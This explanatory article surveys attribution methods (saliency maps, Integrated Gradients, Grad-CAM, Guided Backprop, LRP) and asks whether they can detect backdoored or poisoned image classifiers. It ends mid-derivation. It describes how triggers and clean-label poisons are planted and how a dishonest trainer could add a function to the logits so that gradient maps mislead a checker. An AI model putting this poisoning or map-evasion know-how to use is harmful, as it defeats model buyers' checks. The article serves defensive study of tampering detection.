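# Can attribution maps expose a poisoned neural network? Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, Integrated Gradients and saliency maps tested on models with hidden targeted behaviour

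## What is being checked and what the checker has

Attribution methods help explain one of a neural network's outputs by scoring each part of a given input, such as a pixel or a word, for how much it mattered to that output. The scores, laid over the input, form an attribution map, which many papers call a heatmap or saliency map. Well-known methods include plain saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. People mostly use these methods to explain single decisions, such as why a network labels a photograph as a dog. Some researchers have also proposed using them to check models that someone may have tampered with.

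In practice, the model being checked comes from someone else. For example, a company that needs a network to recognise road signs but lacks the hardware to train one may pay a contractor or download a finished model. It tests the model on labelled images it has kept back and accepts it if the accuracy reaches a target. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described this arrangement and showed that a dishonest trainer can pass the test with a model that fails on inputs the trainer chooses. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, starts from the same situation and adds that the buyer often has little or no view of the training data. The buyer therefore has a model with normal test accuracy and wants to know whether it misbehaves on inputs that nobody has shown them.

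### Logits, ReLU units and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input, here mostly an image written as a long list of pixel values x, and returns one number for each class it can recognise. A neural network computes these numbers in layers. If a₍ᵢ₋₁₎ is the list of values that leaves one layer, the next layer computes

aᵢ = φ(wᵢ a₍ᵢ₋₁₎ + bᵢ)

where training has set the weights wᵢ and the biases bᵢ, and φ is a simple function that acts on each value separately. A common choice for φ is the ReLU, which passes a positive value on and turns a negative one into zero. The last layer multiplies and adds once more, without a ReLU, and its results are the logits: f_c(x) is the network's raw score for class c. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest logit also has the highest probability, and that class is the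 network's answer. Many attribution methods explain the logit, since a probability can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fell.

The gradient of a logit with respect to the image is a list of slopes, one per pixel. If a pixel's slope is 3, raising its value by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in a single pass from the output back to the input, multiplying by each layer's weights. At a ReLU, the signal passes through if the unit was active for this image and stops if the unit's output was zero. Training uses the same procedure to calculate how to change the weights to reduce errors. An attribution method keeps the weights fixed and carries the calculation one step further back, to the pixels.

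### Backdoors, targeted poisoning and spurious cues

A backdoor, or trojan, is planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is in the input. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, write the stamping of a trigger onto an image as

x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·Δ

Δ is the pattern, and M is a mask the size of the image, with a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel. The pattern replaces the image where M is 1, leaves it unchanged where M is 0, and blends with it at values in between. The smallest trigger that Gu and colleagues tried was one bright pixel in the corner of a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, so its mask has a single 1 and 783 zeros.

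To plant a backdoor, Gu and colleagues copied some of the training images, added a trigger to the copies, gave them the label they wanted the trigger to produce, and trained on the originals and the copies together. In one of their road-sign detectors, the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The detector scored 89.3% on clean images, against 90.0% for one trained without the altered copies, and it labelled 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Accuracy on real speed-limit signs fell more than the average, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a buyer with no untampered detector for comparison could hardly infer tampering from that.

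Some triggers work only under certain conditions. The TrojAI teams built models in which a coloured polygon changes the answer only on one class of object, only in one part of the image, or only when it is red. They also used colour filters, such as a sepia tone, as triggers. A filter covers the whole photograph, so there is no small region for a map to highlight.

Targeted poisoning does without a trigger. The attacker picks certain inputs in advance, leaves them unmodified, and tampers with training so that the finished model gives them a chosen wrong label. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did this with a network that tells dogs from fish. Suppose the attacker wants it to call one particular fish photograph, t, a dog. The attacker takes an ordinary dog photograph, b, and looks for an image p that minimises

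‖h(p) − h(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

where h gives the values in the last layer before the logits and β sets the balance between the two terms. The second term keeps p looking like the dog, so an honest person will label it "dog". The first term moves p next to the fish inside the network. When training then teaches the network to call p a dog, the fish next to it tends to end up on the dog side as well.

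Shafahi and colleagues ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target image and a single poisoned training image, and it worked every time. Test accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. However, the set-up favoured the attacker because only the last layer was trained, and it had more weights than there were training images. When they retrained every layer of a different network, they used about 50 poisoned images per target and succeeded up to 60% of the time.

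An attacker can also plant hidden targeted behaviour without altering any training data. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) studied models that many participants train jointly, each sending changes to the weights. One dishonest participant sent manipulated changes until the shared model classified a chosen picture of a sandal as a sneaker, while its accuracy on other images stayed good.

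A model can also go wrong on particular inputs without an attacker. It may rely on a spurious cue, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons on images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved to other corners, because it had learned to classify them by location instead of shape.

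Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it.) Ranking patients only by hospital would have given an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data, and a separate network correctly identified which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time.

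That is suggestive, but hospitals differ in many ways, so Zech and colleagues also built training sets in which they fixed the rates of pneumonia. When the rates were equal at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test images. When the rates differed tenfold, its performance improved on the pooled images but not in Indiana. They could not rule out other differences between the hospitals, but the experiment is strong evidence that the network was using the hospital as a cue.

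### Why test accuracy misses them

The accuracy test misses a backdoor because the test images carry no trigger. A poisoned target is at most one image among many, and in a test set of 10,000 images one wrong answer lowers accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point. The test also misses a spurious cue, because the cue appears throughout the test set and raises accuracy. Test images from the same source as the training images contain the same accidental pattern. Geirhos and colleagues point out that shape, position and the number of white pixels all solve their star-and-moon task, and that no test on images of the same kind can show which of these a network uses.

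The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses the term availability poisoning for attacks that damage a model on all its inputs, and notes that they usually show up in ordinary performance figures. An attacker who wants the buyer to accept the model will avoid such attacks.

Strange behaviour in a model may be a planted backdoor or an accident, and it may be impossible to tell which from the behaviour alone. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed that without assumptions about the structure of the training data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs in the data naturally. Their result concerns the search for poisoned training examples, and a buyer who has only the finished model usually knows even less. Reese and colleagues met the same difficulty in practice. They found models with "natural trojans", shortcuts that nobody planted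 but that an attacker could still exploit. Their detectors also raised false alarms over models that were merely bad at some class.

Adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone alters after training to fool an ordinary network, add to the confusion. A patch that changes a clean model's answer looks, from outside, much like a trigger. The distinction may matter less to a buyer than to a prosecutor, since a road-sign detector that a sticker can fool is dangerous whoever is to blame. But it matters a great deal when judging a detection method, because the method's score depends on which of these cases count as hits.

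### Three jobs and their requirements

"Detecting a backdoor" can refer to several tasks, which papers often conflate. Model detection is deciding whether a model has a planted behaviour. Input detection is deciding whether a given input triggers one. Trigger localisation is finding which part of an input triggered it. The terminology in papers can also be confusing. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) uses "localize" for picking out the inputs on which a model behaves oddly, which is input detection. Lin and colleagues do trigger localisation to evaluate attribution maps, measuring how well a map's bright region overlaps the trigger. A method can do well at one task and badly at another, so a good result is hard to interpret without knowing which task was tested.

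The jobs also call for different materials.

| Job | Weights of the model | Clean data | Reference models | Triggered input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model detection | Usually | Usually | Yes, if the check compares maps between models | No |
| Input detection | Only for maps that need a backward pass | Usually, to establish what is normal | For some methods | Not in advance: the input under suspicion is enough |
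| Trigger localisation | Only for maps that need a backward pass | No | No | Yes |

Model detection is the buyer's job, and it is the hard one because the buyer has no triggered input to examine. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes an approach that reconstructs the trigger without using maps. The defender uses the suspect model and a clean validation set to search, for each class, for the smallest change that makes the model assign images of other classes to it. If one class needs a far smaller change than the rest, the defender suspects a backdoor targeting that class. This requires no other models, but the amount of computation grows with the number of classes.

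A map from the suspect model means little without maps from other models to compare it with, because even two clean networks with the same design and training data will give somewhat different maps if their training started from different random numbers. Denain and Steinhardt therefore trained twelve clean reference models to see how much the maps vary without tampering. This is sensible for an experiment, but a buyer who could do the same would have no need for the suspect model. A more realistic buyer has to get reference models from elsewhere, and these may differ from the suspect in ways unrelated to tampering.

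Input detection happens later, when the model is in use and images arrive one by one. STRIP, for instance, blends each incoming image with other images and compares the model's predictions. If the prediction hardly changes whatever the image is blended with, something in the image is overriding everything else. Trigger localisation happens later still, once somebody has an input that they know or believe set off the hidden behaviour. It requires the fewest other models and the least data, but by then the most important question, whether the model has a backdoor at all, has already been answered.

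Research on defences often assumes that the checker has substantial resources. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a model after training, which is when a buyer receives it. Many need auxiliary models, which the checker often has to train from scratch, and it is standard to assume that the checker has a trusted set of clean data. Most of the papers do not discuss how the defence affects a model with no backdoor, which a buyer would want to know first, since most models on offer are presumably clean.

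### The hope behind the maps

Two networks can give the same label to a photograph of a sign, one by using the sign's shape and the other by using a sticker on it. Accuracy on that image can't distinguish them. Attribution maps seem to offer a way to tell them apart, because models that reach the same answer in different ways should produce different maps. A person or program could then notice the difference without knowing beforehand what to look for.

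An attribution map can expose a poisoned network only if the map depends on what the network learned, and if the poisoned network reaches its output differently from an honest one on an input the checker has. Neither condition is guaranteed. In an early comparison, Bhagoji and colleagues could hardly tell the maps of a poisoned model and an honest one apart.

How much access the checker needs depends on how the method computes its map. Perturbation methods change the input and measure how the output changes. Occlusion slides a blank patch across the image and scores each region by how much the output changes when the patch covers it. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides random selections of the image's regions, fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, and uses that model's weights as the scores. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) scores each part of the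 input by its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that averages how much the output changes when that part is added to those already present, over every order in which the parts could be added. The checker can use all of these methods on a model it can only query, but must run the model many times to produce one map. Gradient-based methods usually need far fewer runs but require the model's weights.

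## Gradient maps, from plain saliency to Integrated Gradients

A checker with the model's weights can compute the simplest attribution map in a single backward pass. Several better-known methods repeat, average or modify that calculation. Each has settings the user must choose, and a poor choice can keep a trigger from appearing in the map.

### Plain saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, whose score for a class is f_c(x) = w·x + b. The size of each weight in w shows how strongly the score reacts to that pixel. A deep network isn't linear, but it behaves almost linearly for small changes d around one particular image x:

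f_c(x + d) ≈ f_c(x) + w·d, where w = ∂f_c/∂x at the image x

So the gradient of the logit can play the part of the weights. A colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue) and therefore three slopes. Simonyan and colleagues ignored the signs and kept the largest:

M(pixel) = max over the three colours of |∂f_c/∂x|

A pixel is bright in this map if a small change to it would move the score a lot.

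To test whether the maps carried useful information, they entered the 2013 localisation contest for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The task was to draw a box around the object. They had trained their network only on class labels and derived the boxes from the saliency maps. All five of the network's guesses were wrong on 46.4% of the test images, against 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from boxes. The result was partly due to a separate colour-segmentation step, which they added because a saliency map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object, such as the head of an animal.

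### Sensitivity and contribution

A slope measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, which differs from how much the pixel contributed to the score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with two investments, x₁ and x₂, that grow over ten years into a total capital of

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

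The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar is better invested in x₂. But suppose the investor started with $100,000 in x₁ and $1,000 in x₂. Then x₁ produced $105,000 of the final $115,000 and x₂ only $10,000, so x₁ ranks first by contribution to the total.

Someone who wants to know why a detector called a stop sign a speed-limit sign is asking about contribution. The obvious fix is to multiply each slope by the pixel's value, as in the investment example:

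attribution of pixel i = xᵢ · ∂f_c/∂xᵢ

This is gradient times input. The attributions add up exactly to the score in a linear model without a bias, but generally not in a deep network, because the slope may change away from x.

Multiplying the gradient by the input also has side effects. If the software stores black as 0, a black pixel always scores zero, so the map for a black ball on a white background will not show the ball, even if the classifier recognises it correctly. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives this example and adds that the product often looks sharper than the gradient alone, but some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. An edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none.

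The scores also depend on how the software encodes the image. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows this by adding a constant to the input and adjusting the first layer's biases to cancel it, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The gradient stays the same, but gradient times input changes because the pixel values have changed.

### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps often have bright pixels scattered over parts of the image that seem irrelevant. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that this happens because the gradient fluctuates with tiny changes to the image. They altered a photograph in small steps, ending with a copy that a person could not distinguish from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel varied widely. The gradient at any one point may therefore mean little.

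Their remedy is to add random noise to the image n times, compute a gradient map for each noisy copy, and average the maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M_c(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

The user chooses the noise level σ and the number of samples n. Setting σ to zero gives the plain gradient map. Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values removed most of the speckle and kept the structure of the image, though the best level varied between images. More samples give a smoother map, but each requires a backward pass, and they saw little further change beyond 50. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces some of the remaining speckle to the noise itself, which pushes some pixels outside the valid range, for example by making them brighter than white.

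Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, because nobody knew what a correct map would look like. They concede that the network may use the scattered pixels in a plain map. Someone looking for a backdoor can't ignore that possibility, as most users perhaps can, because the smallest trigger Gu and colleagues used was one pixel. The noise may also stop a delicate trigger from working in some of the copies, in which case the average mixes maps of two different behaviours.

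### Integrated Gradients

Averaging over nearby images does not help if the slope is close to zero throughout the neighbourhood. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a tiny network with this problem:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a gradient map gives x no importance, although only x could have raised the output. This is called saturation. When a network's score for an answer is already very high, making a sticker slightly brighter or dimmer may hardly change the score, even if the sticker caused the answer.

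Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by starting from a neutral image, the baseline input x₀, and fading gradually to the real image x. It averages each pixel's slope along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x₀ + α(x − x₀))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the output being explained, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the tiny network, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the input's change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole rise in the output.

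A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced images:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂F(x₀ + (k/m)(x − x₀))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system, which was more strongly nonlinear.

They chose the formula because it satisfies certain axioms, after concluding that experiments couldn't separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. The main axioms are:

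- Completeness: the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x₀).
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. A second part of the axiom requires a zero for any feature on which the output does not depend.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, however they differ inside.

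The plain gradient violates sensitivity in the tiny network. Completeness guarantees the first part of sensitivity, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must receive the entire change in output. Implementation invariance holds for any method built purely from gradients of the output, but not for Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes scores back through the layers by its own rules. The user can also check completeness in practice, and should increase m if the attributions don't add up to the difference between the two outputs.

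Other methods also satisfy these axioms. For example, one could fade in the left half of the image before the right half, and the attributions would still add up. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight path because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms, each of which only Integrated Gradients satisfies within a class of attribution methods.

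Even so, Integrated Gradients can divide credit differently from other attribution methods. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), it gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the whole path. The Shapley value, which SHAP uses, gives x₁ and x₂ half each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. The choice could matter for a trigger that works only when two marks are present, since the map might show only one of them.

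### The baseline input

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gets a score near zero, and for images they use a black one. Integrated Gradients multiplies by (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ), which causes the same problem as in gradient times input, because a pixel that matches the baseline gets an attribution of exactly zero, however the network uses it. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients therefore can't highlight a trigger that is a black square.

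Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show this with a photograph of a killer whale, whose black parts stay dark in the map. They also describe a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but an all-zero baseline would give it no importance. They compare several alternative baselines for images.

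| Baseline | Reason for using it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | Shows no object | Black pixels always score zero |
| Image as far as possible from the input | No pixel matches its baseline | Contains a lot of information about the input |
| Blurred copy of the input | Removes detail | Favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
| Random noise | Has no structure | Pixels that happen to match the noise score near zero, unless the user averages over many draws |
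| Many training images, averaged over | Represents typical inputs | Needs such images and more computation |

With a blurred baseline, the middle of a large plain sticker would score lower than its edges. Expected gradients averages over baselines drawn from the training images, so it doesn't consistently overlook any one colour. But it requires data that a buyer may not have, and the sum converges more slowly.

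To compare the baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images and measured how fast the logit fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when pixels were removed by blurring, which suggests that the test favours baselines that match the way pixels are removed. They did not name an overall best baseline.

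The best baseline would differ from the input only in the pixels that caused the output. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proves that all of the attribution then falls on those pixels. For a backdoor, this baseline would be the same photograph without the trigger, so every pixel outside the trigger would score zero. But a checker who can produce that photograph already knows where the trigger is.

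Software defaults can also mislead. Many programs subtract the average colour of the training images before passing an image to the network, which makes an all-zero baseline mid-grey rather than black. Denain and Steinhardt ran Integrated Gradients with the default settings of the software library Captum, which uses an all-zero baseline. This reasonably tests what most users would get, but it doesn't show how well the method could do with a baseline chosen for the task.

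*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the zero baseline "often pathological" and points out that the early part of the path passes through images unlike any in the training data, where nothing has constrained the slopes. In the network that Sturmfels and colleagues studied, much of the attribution came from this part of the path, because the output rose quickly while the image was still faint and then levelled off. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) replaces the straight path with one that brings in the dominant structure of the image first, and reports cleaner maps. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) aims to reduce the dependence on one baseline with less computation than expected gradients.

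### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of values that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, which stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels. They chose that layer because its filters respond to complex things such as parts of objects, while its feature maps still show where those things are in the image.

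The method first gives each feature map Aₖ a weight, which is the average slope of the logit over the Z cells of the grid:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f_c/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero:

L_c = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

The ReLU removes regions that are evidence against the class. Without it, the maps sometimes covered more than the target object. The user then stretches the result to the size of the image.

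In VGG, a widely used network, the grid has 14 by 14 cells. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a one-pixel trigger could appear only as a blurred patch. The averaging can also dilute a local effect. If the logit depends on a filter in only one of the 196 cells, the filter's weight is 1/196 of the slope in that cell.

Grad-CAM's map is less detailed than a pixel-level map but more specific to the class being explained. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues got a map for "tiger cat" that covered only the cat and one for "boxer" that covered only the dog. Finer methods that carry gradients back to the pixels gave almost the same picture for both classes. This specificity helps when investigating why the network gave a particular wrong answer. Grad-CAM's improvement at finding objects was more modest. With one guess per method, its boxes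 led to an error rate of 56.5% on ImageNet, against 61.1% for boxes made from plain saliency maps of the same network.

### Signs and colours

A pixel with a positive attribution supports the class, and one with a negative attribution counts against it. Whether to keep the sign depends on the images. Smilkov and colleagues found signed gradients useful for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, but got clearer maps for ImageNet photographs by taking absolute values. The gradient for a ball, for example, may be positive if the ball is lighter than its background and negative if it is darker, though the ball is equally important in both cases.

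In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of using absolute values on attribution maps for networks with backdoors. They took images with a trigger, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the same pixels from the clean image, and checked how often the trigger still worked and how much of it lay among those pixels. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did better with absolute values on all three image collections, while Grad-CAM hardly changed. Integrated Gradients benefited less from absolute values when the images were darker, and so closer to the black baseline.

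Combining the three colours can also lose information. Suppose a pixel scores +3 for red, −3 for blue and 0 for green. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value, which is 3. Sturmfels and colleagues add the scores before taking the absolute value, which gives 0.

The last step is to turn the scores into brightness. A few pixels usually score far higher than the rest, and if the scale runs up to the highest score, the map may look almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the scores at the 99th percentile. In a 28-by-28-pixel image, this gives the top eight or so pixels the same brightness, so the picture wouldn't show it if a single-pixel trigger scored a hundred times higher than the next pixel. Scaling each map to its own maximum causes a similar problem when comparing two models, because a map with tiny scores can look just like one with huge scores. A checker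 should compare the numbers as well as the pictures.

### Logits or probabilities

The user must also decide which output to explain. The gradient of a probability p_c is

∂p_c/∂x = p_c · (∂f_c/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ · ∂fⱼ/∂x)

where the sum runs over all classes. As p_c approaches 1, the two terms in the bracket cancel, and the gradient shrinks towards zero. A confident answer therefore has a nearly blank gradient map, and the colour scale then brightens whatever is left. Logits don't have this problem. Yang and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients did better on logits, while Grad-CAM did better on probabilities, even though its inventors used logits. For plain gradients the results were mixed, but logits were better for locating the trigger. The differences shrank as the number of classes grew.

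However, logits have a weakness that matters when the person who trained the model may be dishonest. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider what happens if someone adds the same function g(x) to every logit. The probabilities stay exactly the same:

e^(f_c + g) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ + g) = e^g · e^(f_c) / (e^g · Σⱼ e^(fⱼ)) = p_c

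Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the network's answers unchanged, but it changes the gradient of each logit from ∂f_c/∂x to ∂f_c/∂x + ∂g/∂x, and g can be any function. If g is a large multiple of the brightness of the top left corner, the corner will light up in the gradient map of every image, though it has no effect on any answer. Integrated Gradients on logits has the same weakness, because the attributions for f_c + g are those for f_c plus those for g. This doesn't violate implementation invariance, since the two networks have different logits, but that doesn't help a buyer who cares only about the answers.

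Explaining a probability, or the difference between two logits, removes g, but gradients can still be distorted in other ways. Srinivas and Fleuret also add a fine ripple, ε·sin(mx), to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by up to 10. Integrated Gradients should suffer less from such ripples, because the ups and downs largely cancel along the path.

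Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation, which seems to conflict with the results of Yang and colleagues. The two can be reconciled because Yang and colleagues planted backdoors in their networks but didn't try to disguise them in the maps. Logits may well be the better choice for such networks, but a poor one if the trainer expected somebody to compute maps.

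Although logit gradients can be anything, they often pick out the object in an ordinary network. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is partly because they reflect what images of a class typically look like, instead of how the network tells classes apart. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra term that pushed the logits either towards or away from a good statistical model of the images. They then replaced the pixels that each map ranked as least important and measured how well accuracy held up. The networks with the better statistical model did better, but they might simply have been more robust to altered images. So Srinivas and Fleuret used the gradients of all the networks to choose which pixels to replace in the input to one standard network. Gradients from the networks with the better statistical model identified the standard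 network's unimportant pixels more accurately than its own gradients did. This is a problem for anyone checking a network for poisoning, because much of a convincing gradient map's quality may come from what the photographs have in common, and rather little from the network being checked.

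## DeConvNet, Guided Backprop and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation

SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM all use true gradients but differ in where they compute them and how they combine them. DeConvNet, Guided Backprop and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) change the backward pass, so the values they assign to pixels are usually not gradients. DeConvNet and Guided Backprop change only how the backward pass handles ReLUs. LRP divides the class score among the units that produced it.

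### Three rules for a ReLU

Suppose a ReLU unit received the value z on the forward pass, and a signal s reaches it from the layer above on the backward pass. The plain gradient passes s on only if z is positive. DeConvNet passes s on only if s itself is positive, regardless of z. Guided Backprop passes s on only if both are positive.

| z | s | Plain gradient | DeConvNet | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
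| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see what makes units in the middle of a network respond. They run an image through the network, set every activation in one layer to zero except the one under study, and run the layers in reverse. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small region and discards its position, so they record the positions on the forward pass and return the values to them on the reverse pass. At each ReLU they set negative values to zero, because the original feature maps contain none. They then apply the network's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

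They did this for the images that activated each feature map most strongly. In one case the images seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the feature map was responding to grass in the background. Such a finding would be useful to someone looking for a spurious cue, but it required going through the feature maps one at a time. The pictures also helped to improve an earlier, well-known network. Those for its first two layers showed gaps and distortions, so Zeiler and Fergus shrank its first filters from 11 pixels to 7 and moved them 2 pixels at a time instead of 4, and accuracy rose.

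Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced Guided Backprop in *Striving for Simplicity*, after training a network without max-pooling. The network had no pooling positions for DeConvNet to record, and DeConvNet gave no recognisable pictures of its higher layers. They reasoned that a unit in a higher layer responds to many different patterns, so a picture has to be tied to a particular image. The plain gradient is already tied to the image because it depends on which ReLUs the image switched on. Guided Backprop combines this condition with DeConvNet's, and it gave much sharper pictures with or without pooling. They judged the pictures by eye, and their aim was to show what a unit responds to, not to explain a class score.

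The sharpness comes partly from discarding every negative signal, which also discards information. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3, the output falls from 2 to 0 as x₂ rises from 0 to 2. But DeConvNet and Guided Backprop both give x₂ a score of zero for every input, because the backward signal reaching ReLU(x₂) is negative and both methods set it to zero.

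Both methods could miss a trigger in the same way. Suppose a sticker raises the score for "speed limit" by partly suppressing a unit that counts against that class. The signal at that unit is negative, so neither method credits the sticker through that unit, though a plain gradient would. It is also unclear how much the maps depend on the network's weights, since *When Explanations Lie* found that DeConvNet, Guided Backprop and LRP all failed tests that randomise those weights.

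### Sharing out the class score

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP to measure contribution directly. Let aᵢ be the output of a single unit i, and wᵢⱼ the weight that connects it to unit j in the next layer. Unit i contributes zᵢⱼ to unit j, whose total before the ReLU is zⱼ:

zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ and zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ

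LRP gives the logit of the chosen class a relevance equal to its value, f_c(x), and gives the other logits zero. It then works backwards, and each unit hands its relevance Rⱼ to the units below in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged. If a unit has a relevance of 2, no bias, and contributions of 6, 2 and −6 from three units below, those units receive relevance scores of 6, 2 and −6. A negative score means the unit lowered the result.

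The three scores add up to 2, so the step has neither created nor destroyed relevance. If that holds in every layer, the pixel scores add up to the class score:

f_c(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ = … = Σ R over all pixels

Bach and colleagues call this conservation, and they count any formula that satisfies it as a version of LRP. They also show that conservation alone doesn't make a map meaningful. A rule could share out relevance by the absolute size of each contribution, which in the example would give about 0.86, 0.29 and 0.86. The total would still be 2, but the unit with the negative contribution would get as much relevance as the unit with the largest positive one.

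Biases complicate matters, because a bias contributes to zⱼ but is not a unit that can pass relevance further down. The inputs of unit j together receive only

Rⱼ · (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ)

If the inputs contribute 1 and the bias 3, three quarters of the relevance disappears. With a negative bias, the inputs receive more relevance than there was to share. Exact conservation can be restored by leaving the bias out of the denominator, so that the inputs take over its share in proportion to their own, or by dividing the missing relevance among the inputs. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) keeps the bias in the denominator, while the formula in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* leaves it out. If a network's biases make it favour some class by default, exact conservation also assigns that preference to the pixels.

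### Why the basic rule equals gradient times input

In a ReLU network, the basic rule with the bias in the denominator gives the same map as gradient times input. To see why, divide each unit's relevance by its output and call the result cⱼ = Rⱼ/aⱼ. An active ReLU unit has aⱼ = zⱼ, so the basic rule becomes

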